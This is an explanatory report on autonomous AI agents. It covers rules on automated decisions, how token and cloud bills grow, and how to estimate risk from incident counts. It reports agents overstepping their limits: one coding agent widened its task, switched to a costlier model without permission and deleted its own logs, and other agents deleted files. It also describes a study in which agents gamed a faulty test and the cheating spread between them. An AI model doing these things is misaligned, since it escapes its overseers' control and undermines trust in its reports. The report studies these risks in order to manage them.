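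Employers will soon face more scrutiny over automated hiring. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (December 2026) reports that the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The action could produce better guidance on when a single click counts as a human decision.

### Rules for financial firms

For decades, financial firms have used software that acts without approval, and many of the rules that apply to them focus on limits, supervision and records. In the United States, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed set credit limits or appear to be mistakes, but it does not require a person to approve each order.

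Those controls were inadequate at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012 its faulty software sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The software was not an AI agent, but staff could easily ignore warnings about a fast-acting agent too.

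EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to monitor trading in real time, generate alerts within five seconds and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. An autonomous agent could meet these requirements if its limits and emergency stop worked independently of its model. The firm would still need people to understand and respond to the alerts.

Supervision and record-keeping rules also apply when an agent does the work. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI as they do any other technology. Brokers must generally keep business communications for at least three years, so a firm needs retrievable records of what its agent writes to clients. American lenders must be able to give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, which is difficult if the agent stored only a score.

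The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, report major incidents and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. A bank whose agents all rely on one developer's model should therefore know what it would do if that model became unavailable. Having a person approve the agents' actions would not satisfy this requirement, because it concerns the bank's dependence on the supplier.

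Financial firms already subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following those rules, and can keep the required logs with their existing records.

American banks have less specific guidance. Hsu and colleagues report that SR 26-2, the guidance on managing model risk that federal regulators issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still operate safely and obey consumer law, but they have no shared method for showing that an agent is reliable.

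### US state laws

Among American states' rules on automated decisions, California's privacy regulations come closest to the European idea of meaningful review. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, lending and housing. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

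These regulations took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Companies must give notice beforehand, explain the technology's use on request and usually let people opt out. A company can avoid offering the opt-out in some cases, for example by letting people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. The rules do not forbid automated decisions, but they would probably cover a decision that a person approves without properly reviewing it.

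California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people that they are using AI. New York City requires annual bias audits for certain hiring tools. An employer with an attentive human reviewer could still break these rules, because they cover discriminatory results, notice, record-keeping and audits.

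Colorado's rules are less settled. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then in 2025 postponed it until 30 June 2026 while legislators argued about rewriting it. A company that hires there should check the current text before relying on a summary.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Companies must still follow Singapore's laws, including its data protection law.

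The framework is more specific to agents than the AI Act. It recommends requiring human approval for consequential steps and checking whether human oversight remains effective, because people may come to trust a system that has worked well before. It also warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others, according to Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. A company could follow this advice and still let an agent do most of its work alone.

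### Compliance failures particular to agents

An agent can easily use personal data for a purpose that nobody approved. The GDPR generally requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. If the hiring agent can search the retailer's customer records, it might find that an applicant often returns goods and treat this as a sign of unreliability. The retailer would then have used shopping data to make a hiring decision, even though no employee asked the agent to do this.

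*Agentic AI*, from CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' organisations, notes that agents can retain information after reaching a goal. If an applicant mentions an illness while rearranging an interview, the agent may still have that information when the person applies for another job. A request to delete the applicant's data then has to cover the agent's notes as well as the recruitment database.

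Companies also have trouble recording why an agent acted. A log may show that it opened a CV, ran a search and sent a rejection, but not which fact led to the rejection. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable, for the same reason the PocketOS "confession" was weak evidence. In its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated decision.

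A better record would include the criteria the company set, the data the agent read, the output it produced and any change a person made. It should also identify the setup running at the time. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording the model version, harness, tools, credentials and responsible owner, because a change to any of them can alter what the agent does. Without that information, the retailer may be unable to reproduce a rejection from three months earlier.

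Keeping every record is risky because detailed logs contain personal data, and the GDPR limits how much of it companies may collect and how long they may keep it. But the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for some disputes, since California requires four years for hiring data. A company operating in both the EU and California needs to decide which records it must keep for each group of applicants and who may read them.

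Agents make these problems worse by spreading one action across several companies. The retailer's hiring agent might run on one company's software, use another's model and call a third to verify qualifications. Each may keep only part of the record, and the retailer may have no contractual right to see all of it. An agent that can choose its own tools may also send an applicant's data to a supplier or country the retailer has never assessed. The GDPR requires suitable contracts with such suppliers and safeguards for transfers outside Europe.

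Moving the agent abroad would not necessarily avoid EU law. Cooley notes that the AI Act can apply when companies use an AI system's output within the EU, so an agent run from Texas that ranks applicants for the Dutch warehouse could still be covered. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several other laws that may apply to an agent's provider at the same time, including rules on cybersecurity, data sharing and online services. A person who approves the agent's final rejection usually wouldn't see these transfers, so they couldn't correct a breach that had already happened.

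## Why do unattended agents run up large bills, and what have companies spent?

An unattended agent can run up a large bill because one request can set off hundreds of steps, and each step usually costs more than the one before. If the agent gets stuck, it keeps spending until it reaches a limit or somebody notices. Reported accidents range from $1,000 over a weekend to $1.8 million over five months, and apparently none involved an attacker.

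Accidents probably make up only a small part of what companies spend on agents, though. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI tools in four months, mainly because its engineers used them far more than planned. Spending limits are a good defence against a stuck agent, but a company also has to work out whether ordinary use is worth the price.

### How the bill grows with each step

Developers charge for the tokens a model reads, called input, and charge a higher rate for the tokens it writes, called output. Long runs use far more input than output, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds g tokens, the first step uses g input tokens, the second uses 2g, and the last of T steps uses T × g. The total is:

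g × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, enough for a command and a few pages of results, a run of 50 steps uses 2.55 million input tokens. A run of 200 steps uses 40.2 million, almost sixteen times as much input for four times as many steps.

Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. At that price, the input for the two runs costs $12.75 and $201. Caching reduces these costs, because Anthropic charged 25% more than the input price to store text for that model but 90% less to reuse it. The harness can also reduce costs by replacing the history with a summary, which this example assumes is 10,000 tokens long and is written every 50 steps.

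| Input cost at Opus 4.5's launch prices | 50 steps | 200 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history at full price | $12.75 | $201.00 | 15.8 times |
| Whole history with caching | $1.85 | $22.40 | 12.1 times |
| Summaries at full price | $12.75 | $58.50 | 4.6 times |
| Summaries with caching | $1.85 | $8.32 | 4.5 times |

Caching makes the long run almost 90% cheaper, but it still costs twelve times as much as the short one. Bolin points out that caching keeps the computing work roughly linear, but the bill grows faster than that because the provider charges a little for every cached token at every step.

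With summaries, each 50 steps cost about the same as the previous 50, rather than more. But if a summary omits something the agent needs, the agent takes extra steps to find it again.

Output tokens add less to the bill. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, output costs about $0.63 for the short run and $2.50 for the long one at Opus 4.5's price of $25 per million tokens. A cheaper model would lower all these figures, but it might need more steps to do the same job.

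Waiting for human approval can make an agent's next step more expensive. In 2025, Anthropic's cache expired by default after five minutes without use. If an agent with a history of 200,000 tokens waits ten minutes for someone to approve an action, its next step costs about $1.25 instead of 10 cents. Twenty such waits would add about $23 to the bill, which is small compared with the cost of the reviewer's time.

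### Retries, helper agents and cloud servers

When a tool call fails, the agent often tries again, and every failed attempt stays in the history. If the agent in the example got stuck after 50 useful steps and retried 100 times without success, the retries would use 20.1 million input tokens. At full price they would cost $100.50, nearly eight times as much as the useful work.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, cites a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant on a much faster loop. An agent at a global financial-services company was reconciling errors in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

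An ordinary program might also have retried forever, but its retries would probably have cost very little, while each of these calls cost about $3.30. The agent also had no rule for when to give up, so it never stopped and passed the bad record to a person, which would have been the safest response.

Splitting a job among helper agents that work in parallel can lower the bill. Four helpers that each take 50 steps use 10.2 million input tokens in total, while one agent that takes all 200 steps uses 40.2 million, because each helper has a shorter history. The saving shrinks if every helper has to read the same files, and disappears if the main agent starts far more helpers than the job needs.

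An OpenAI coding agent seems to have used an estimated $78,000 in tokens before anyone noticed on 10 July 2026, according to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026). Someone had asked the agent, which ran on a test version of GPT-5.5, to check a user interface. It expanded the job to include login systems, auditing and release work. It started 826 child tasks and moved to a more expensive model without permission. It also deleted most of its own logs.

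The story is weaker evidence than a company's own account because it comes from a small news site and the cost is an estimate. It still shows why a limit on each task may not be enough. The child tasks cost about $94 each on average, so a $100 limit per task might have let most of them finish.

Running several agents at once is becoming common. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. A person running several long jobs at once is less likely to notice when one goes wrong.

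Some of the largest charges may not be for tokens. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large AWS servers to scan a hobbyist network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, although AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

At Amazon's standard prices, five servers of that size cost about $260 a day, so most of the bill probably came from other charges, such as network traffic or storage. A cap on tokens would have prevented almost none of this spending. An agent that can open a cloud account can spend money on any service the account offers, and its token bill may still look normal.

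### What a watching person would have noticed

In the most expensive documented accident, Amazon spent $1.8 million running a Claude model on a job that failed, going 860% over budget, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*. The job was to match information about authors with product listings. Amazon didn't notice the overrun for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). *Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude* explains that the figures come from the Financial Times, whose sources described an internal meeting on 28 July.

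If spending was steady, the project cost about $12,000 a day and used its whole budget in under three weeks. Anyone who compared the bill with the budget at the end of the first month could have stopped the project and saved more than $1.4 million.

It is less clear that an agent caused the overrun. 凤凰网's *亚马逊员工让AI写代码误烧1215万元* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal, attributes it to an AI-written program with no limit on how often it could call the model. If so, the cost came from an ordinary program making too many requests, not from an agent choosing its own steps. Either way, the accounting failed because nobody received a warning while the money was being spent.

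A person could have spotted most of these accidents without reading every action:

| Case | Average rate of spending | What a person could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent (Churchill) | Over $800 a minute | The same correction failing again and again |
| Hobby network (Cross) | About $270 an hour | Five large servers for a very small job |
| Amazon's matching job (TechSpot) | About $12,000 a day | Charges above the whole budget within three weeks |

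A monthly check would have prevented most of Amazon's loss, but the accounting agent's spending had to be caught within minutes. Continuous human supervision is therefore an expensive way to control slow overspending. It may also be too slow to stop an agent that spends quickly, since the accounting agent could have run up $8,000 in charges between checks even if someone had looked every ten minutes.

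People can also overlook the cost of an agent's work while they are supervising it. For *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the American software company Maxio. Jenkins was out to dinner, working on a coding project with Claude by phone, when he checked the usage dashboard and saw that the weekend's session had cost $1,000.

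Jenkins was directing the agent for much of this time, and blames some of the waste on agreeing to one suggestion after another until the project was no longer what Jenkins wanted. The agent's mistakes also cost money. The account automatically charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever the prepaid balance ran out, so the balance didn't limit spending as it normally would. Most Maxio staff have spending limits and must ask for more, but Jenkins had no limit.

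### Attacks that aim at the bill

An attacker can deliberately run up a company's bill, which security specialists call "denial of wallet". Such attacks and accidental loops both fall under a broader risk called "unbounded consumption". Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* reports that this risk ranks sixth on the 2026 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. It was tenth on the 2025 list. The ranking reflects expert concern and does not measure losses.

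The retailer's refund agent would be an easy target if anyone could submit a complaint. An attacker could send 10,000 fake complaints, each written to make the agent look up dozens of old orders. If each complaint led to 50 steps, the input would cost $18,500 at the cached price in the earlier example. The attacker would gain nothing directly, but a competitor or blackmailer might still have a reason to do it.

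Requiring a clerk to approve each refund would not prevent this, because the agent has already used the tokens by the time it requests approval. A limit of ten steps per complaint would reduce the cost of the attack to about $1,700. The retailer could also limit how many complaints each customer can submit and require an order number before the agent starts work.

Other attacks can also run up large bills. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make an agent start cloud servers or repeat an expensive search, or use a stolen credential to run their own work on the company's account. Such attacks could be as expensive as the accidents above, but there is little public evidence of how often they have happened to companies' agents.

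### Why bills rise while prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

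Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly price drops ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to about fivefold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

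The research firm Gartner, cited by Lichtenberg, estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot exchange. If token prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a company that moved a fixed set of tasks from a chatbot to an agent would see its bill return to its old level after about 8 to 16 months.

However, few companies keep their tasks fixed. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's median engineer produced 27 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would have dropped by a factor of about 4.5 over those seven months, so the engineer's output would still have cost about six times as much. The median researcher's output rose 56-fold, and customer support's rose 32-fold.

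The 13-fold fall is in the price of matching an old result, but companies tend not to buy the same level of performance for long. Many users switch to the newest model as soon as it can do harder work, and those who always use the best available model may never see most of the fall.

When a person has to type every request and read every answer, the bill can grow only as fast as that person works. Autonomy removes this limit too, because unattended agents can use tokens overnight, in parallel and while their user is busy with something else. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

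Current prices may also be too low to last. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, argues that developers are in effect subsidising tokens to attract customers. If so, a company that expects prices to keep falling could underestimate its future costs. But competition and better technology have lowered prices for several years, and a company can often move routine work to a cheaper model if one developer raises its prices.

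### Companies that went over budget

Heavy use can exhaust a budget even when nothing malfunctions, and Uber is the clearest example. *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI tools by the end of April. About 95% of its engineers used AI coding tools each month, and AI wrote 70% of the code they submitted. The tools cost between $500 and $2,000 per engineer per month.

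The article estimates the total at $24 million, assuming 6,000 engineers each spent $1,000 a month. The estimate is not Uber's own. At that rate Uber would spend $72 million in a year, about 2% of the $3.4 billion it spent on research and development in 2025, so the overrun was not a large part of its costs.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Landymore. If the $1,000 average is about right, this cap mainly affects the heaviest users. It would still allow 6,000 engineers to spend $9 million a month, more than the estimated $6 million they spent before. The cap makes Uber's maximum bill predictable without necessarily reducing its usual spending.

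Besides the $1.8 million job, another Amazon project had $540,000 in unexpected costs, according to the article on the Chinese portal. The article also reports that Amazon plans to slow or stop AI work automatically when spending reaches a threshold.

A larger figure, $500 million in one month, is much less certain. Lichtenberg writes that Amazon reportedly spent this much on AI after giving staff access without usage caps. Landymore reports that a company spent the same amount on Claude in a month, but does not name the company. The amount may be real, but these reports are too weak a basis for attributing it to Amazon.

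Surveys suggest that smaller overruns are common. Lichtenberg cites one by WitnessAI, which sells software for controlling AI use, in which 68% of American companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. About a third said this happened mostly or always. The survey does not show how often agents ran out of control, because it covers all kinds of AI and some of the budgets may have been too low.

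The heaviest users spend far more than Uber's engineers. Landymore cites research by the corporate card company Ramp, which found that the businesses most committed to AI spend about $7,500 per employee per month. Landymore's earlier article, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (2026), quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro, whose team spends far more on computing than on staff. That team does AI research, so its computing bill may include much more than agents.

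### Separating waste from heavy use

A high bill does not by itself show waste. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a tenth of its researchers were using more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day. This fourfold rise fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

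At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. These are list prices, and OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual costs are probably lower. Another company with the same usage would pay closer to the full amount.

OpenAI has some evidence that its researchers benefit from this spending. In August, they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI accepts that its researchers also had more computing power, so agents may explain only part of the increase. More experiments do not guarantee better research. OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in making heavy use look productive, although it could also save a great deal of computing power by cutting any use that was pointless.

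The comparison is harder at Uber. Landymore reports that a senior Uber executive saw no clear productivity gains to match the cost. Engineers may have produced more code without Uber getting more features that customers wanted. The gain needed to break even seems easy to reach. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, AI use that costs $1,000 a month pays for itself once it saves 5% of the engineer's time, or about two hours a week.

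Waste is easier to recognise when a much cheaper method would give the same result. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, according to which a big source of token use was staff converting PDF files into presentation slides. The slides may have been useful, but staff probably did not need an expensive model to make them.

Some companies encouraged this sort of use. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Employees can climb such a ranking by starting agents on jobs that nobody needs. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards, according to Landymore.

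Jenkins now uses cheap models for simple work and saves the most expensive ones for planning. Jenkins also uses an add-on that makes the model reply in short, blunt sentences, and estimates that this cuts token use by 70%. The saving on an agent's total bill may be much smaller, because files and tool results stay the same length. If replies make up 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds to the agent's history, making them 70% shorter reduces the history's growth by about 18%.

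A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article suggested a better measure, the cost of each completed task that someone can check. That cost should include failed attempts and the labour of human review. An agent that costs $10 a run and succeeds half the time costs $20 per success, before the cost of review. By this measure, all the money spent on Amazon's matching job was wasted, while an expensive research agent might be good value.

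### How companies limit spending

Many companies have no automatic way to stop an agent that is spending too much. In an August survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat, 21% relied solely on monitoring after the fact, such as reading logs, and could not cut off spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Another 30% used caps or throttling built into their agent platform, and 25% had built their own gateway, a program that sits between agents and models and can block requests.

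The remaining quarter sent work to cheaper models where possible, which lowers the bill but does not stop a loop. The four shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each company gave only its main method. Some companies that chose cheaper models may therefore also lack a real-time stop, so the true share without one could be higher than 21%.

The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Companies with at least 10,000 employees did slightly better than smaller ones, at 18% against 23%, but the survey is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

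CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026) recommends using several limits together because each one misses something:

| Limit | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Slow overruns, if someone responds | Fast loops, and anything that happens when nobody is available |
| Step or time limit | A run that never finishes | Many short runs, or a few very expensive steps |
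| Block on repeated calls | An agent making the same request again and again | A loop in which each request is slightly different |
| Budget per task | One task that costs too much for any reason | Hundreds of tasks that each stay within budget |
| Hard cap on an account | Total spending through that account | Waste below the cap, and charges on other accounts |

Alerts are the easiest safeguard to add and don't interrupt useful work, but someone has to read them in time. Cloud billing data can also be hours old. An alert based on it would have helped at Amazon, but the accounting agent would have spent its $50,000 before the alert arrived.

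Lowering an agent's step limit reduces its maximum cost more than proportionally, because the last steps are the most expensive. In the earlier example with full-price input, cutting the limit from 200 steps to 100 reduces the maximum cost by 75%. The right limit depends on the job. An agent that sorts complaints may rarely need more than ten steps, while one that rewrites a program may need hundreds.

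A hard cap on the whole account gives the firmest protection, but all agents share it. If a coding agent uses up the monthly allowance by the third of the month, the retailer's refund agent may stop working too, and customers will have to wait. The retailer could avoid this by giving the refund agent its own account and budget. It would also need separate caps for tokens and cloud services, since an agent can overspend on either.

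Stopping an agent partway can also raise the bill. If the 200-step run stops at step 150 and has to start over, it uses 62.9 million input tokens in total, about 56% more than if it had finished the first time. If the agent instead saves its work and a 10,000-token summary, and a new run completes the last 50 steps, the total is 25.7 million. That is less than the uninterrupted run uses, because the new run starts with a much shorter history.

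Some work cannot stop safely at an arbitrary point. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases might leave some in both and others in neither. A better design warns the agent before it reaches the limit, leaves it enough money to finish the current operation, and then pauses the job. A person can then look at the results so far and make one decision about whether to pay for more, instead of hundreds of decisions about single actions. Most of Maxio's staff already have to ask their company to pay for more.

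A company can choose a spending limit by comparing the losses it prevents with the cost of interrupting useful work. Suppose the limit is $20 per task, and 10 of every 1,000 useful tasks reach it. If each interruption wastes $20 in tokens and $15 of someone's time, the limit costs $350 per 1,000 tasks. If an agent would otherwise get stuck on one task in 1,000 and spend $5,000 overnight, the limit saves $4,980 and is worth having. If the stuck agent would spend only $100 before somebody noticed, the limit saves $80, which is less than the $350 it costs.

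## Does total exposure rise with autonomy, and how could anyone measure it?

A company's total exposure can rise with autonomy even if each action becomes safer, because agents that need less supervision do more work. Nobody can yet tell whether this is happening across companies. Public databases show a growing number of incidents, but they don't record how many agents were running or how many actions they took. A company can estimate its own exposure, although rare disasters make any estimate rough.

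### A simple model of expected loss

The loss a company can expect over a given period is roughly four numbers multiplied together:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × share of harmful actions not stopped × average loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, starts from a similar formula for pricing insurance, which multiplies the severity of incidents by their probability and by usage. The version above splits the probability in two because changing the approval process mainly affects how many harmful actions a company stops, not how many its agents attempt.

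Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 is harmful. Both figures are invented, but the shares of harmful actions stopped come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

| Check | Actions | Harmful | Share stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 100,000 | 10 | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Automatic reviewer | 100,000 | 10 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Automatic reviewer, ten times the work | 1,000,000 | 100 | 89% | 11 |

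For the same number of actions, the automatic reviewer lets through 87% fewer harmful ones than the human reviewer does. But if the better check leads the company to run more than about 7.9 times as many actions, more harmful actions get through in total than before. Growth on that scale is plausible, given how fast token use rose among OpenAI's engineers, though tokens are only a rough guide to actions.

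The change can still be worthwhile even if total harm rises. If each harmful action costs £2,000, the monthly loss rises from about £17,000 to £22,000, but the company gets ten times as much work done, so the loss per action falls from about 17p to 2p. An insurer still has to pay for the total, so Trout and colleagues want premiums to depend on how much a company uses AI, not just on its revenue or headcount.

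The example keeps the chance of harm and the average loss fixed, which is unrealistic. A company that lets an agent work alone often also gives it wider permissions and harder jobs, and either could increase the loss.

### Rare, large losses

An average loss can be misleading when one disaster costs more than all the smaller accidents combined. Suppose that of every 1,000 harmful actions, 999 cost £500 each and one costs £5 million. The average is about £5,500, and the disaster accounts for 91% of it.

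If 20 harmful actions a year get through at this company, its expected loss is about £110,000 a year. In a typical year it loses £10,000, and it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without the disaster. Managers relying on those ten years of accounts could underestimate the expected loss by a factor of eleven.

The share of actions that a check stops can be misleading in the same way. If a reviewer blocks 89% of harmful actions but catches only small accidents and always misses the £5 million one, it has removed less than 9% of the expected loss.

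Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from AI are growing because companies are using it for more consequential work. They contrast Air Canada's small dispute over a bereavement fare with a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says false statements in Google's AI search made it lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither case involved an agent taking actions, and a few lawsuits can't establish a trend, but the reason they give for the growth applies to agents too.

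### Errors that happen together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The company can expect one failure a day. If the failures are independent, it will practically never see ten on the same day. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together, it might see no failures for nearly three years and then 1,000 at once. Both cases average one failure a day, but only the second could put the company out of business.

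Agents built on the same model seem to share flaws. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten real incidents in which agents had acted destructively, then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents on them with approval prompts off. Both agents repeated one incident, a file deletion first reported with Anthropic's Cowork, in every session that recreated it. Neither agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions on the other nine incidents.

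A company would have judged its agent safe if it tested the nine harmless situations and useless if it tested the tenth. The nine results are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, because each agent had only three sessions per incident. A failure that happens one time in five would have been missed about half the time.

A shared flaw can also affect many companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that enterprises use through APIs. When one of them updates a model, thousands of deployers may get the same new weakness, whereas a company's employees don't all change their habits at the same time.

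Errors can also build on each other within a single run. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported failures between people and agents. In 38 of 152 incidents where an error went unnoticed, the agent carried it into later actions. The model above would count those actions as separate accidents, although they had one cause.

Agents may learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to write a program and run it against tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass that test.

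Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced this effect but did not remove it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the team's shared record still cheated. So even when a check stops a harmful action, other agents that see the attempt can become more likely to try one themselves.

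Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

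Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The cheating also faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The study is good evidence that a company shouldn't treat the errors of agents working together as independent, but it doesn't show how often office agents would spread errors that cost money.

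### What the incident databases count

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,660 entries on 6 December 2026, but few of them contain any information about agents in companies. Language models select the entries from news about all kinds of AI, and an event can qualify as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The entries for 5 December include a warning from the head of MI6, a student who used AI and a hidden camera to cheat in exams, and a romance scam that bank staff stopped in time.

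The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A talk on its data, Underline's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), described the number as rising and the share as stable. Either trend could result from changes in news coverage. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI investment, the share of incidents falls even if agents are no safer.

The AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, held only 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD's figure is more than a year newer, but most of the sixteenfold difference probably comes from what each database counts.

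*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents and separates actual harm from demonstrations by researchers. Of its 487 records, 184 involved actual harm. Among records of generative systems that had acted themselves, the share involving actual harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

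Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. Their records of approval-gated agents come almost entirely from security researchers who reported a weakness before anyone exploited it. More than half of their records of fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and accidents, which people mostly report because harm has occurred. In a separate check on all 487 records, Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, and the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

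The same faulty reasoning would make human involvement look even worse. In 36 of the records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those (86%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but here they argue against the interpretation that would help the company most.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data security company Cyera, gives a more alarming count. Halamish and Tokarev found 344 cases of damage by agents in companies among 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They report that 188 of these cases involved direct harm with no outside attacker. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude and then reviewed the results by hand.

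The figures are hard to check. Halamish and Tokarev's three categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and elsewhere they describe the 188 as cases that involved production environments. Some examples are individual users' complaints on GitHub, including one about a wiped Windows drive, and others are failures of self-driving taxis. Halamish and Tokarev also treat the AWS outage as damage by an agent, although Amazon disputes the cause.

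Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But if the number of agent actions rose faster than the number of cases, the risk per action fell.

The true number of accidents is almost certainly much higher than 188, because that would be fewer than six a month worldwide. Anthropic alone collected 52 cases of overreach by its own employees' agents, although many may have done no damage.

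### Why silence and publicity distort the counts

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an accident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

If each filter lets through half of the cases, the database records one accident in 64. If growing interest in AI raises each share to 60%, the database records one in 21. Its count triples even though the number of accidents hasn't changed.

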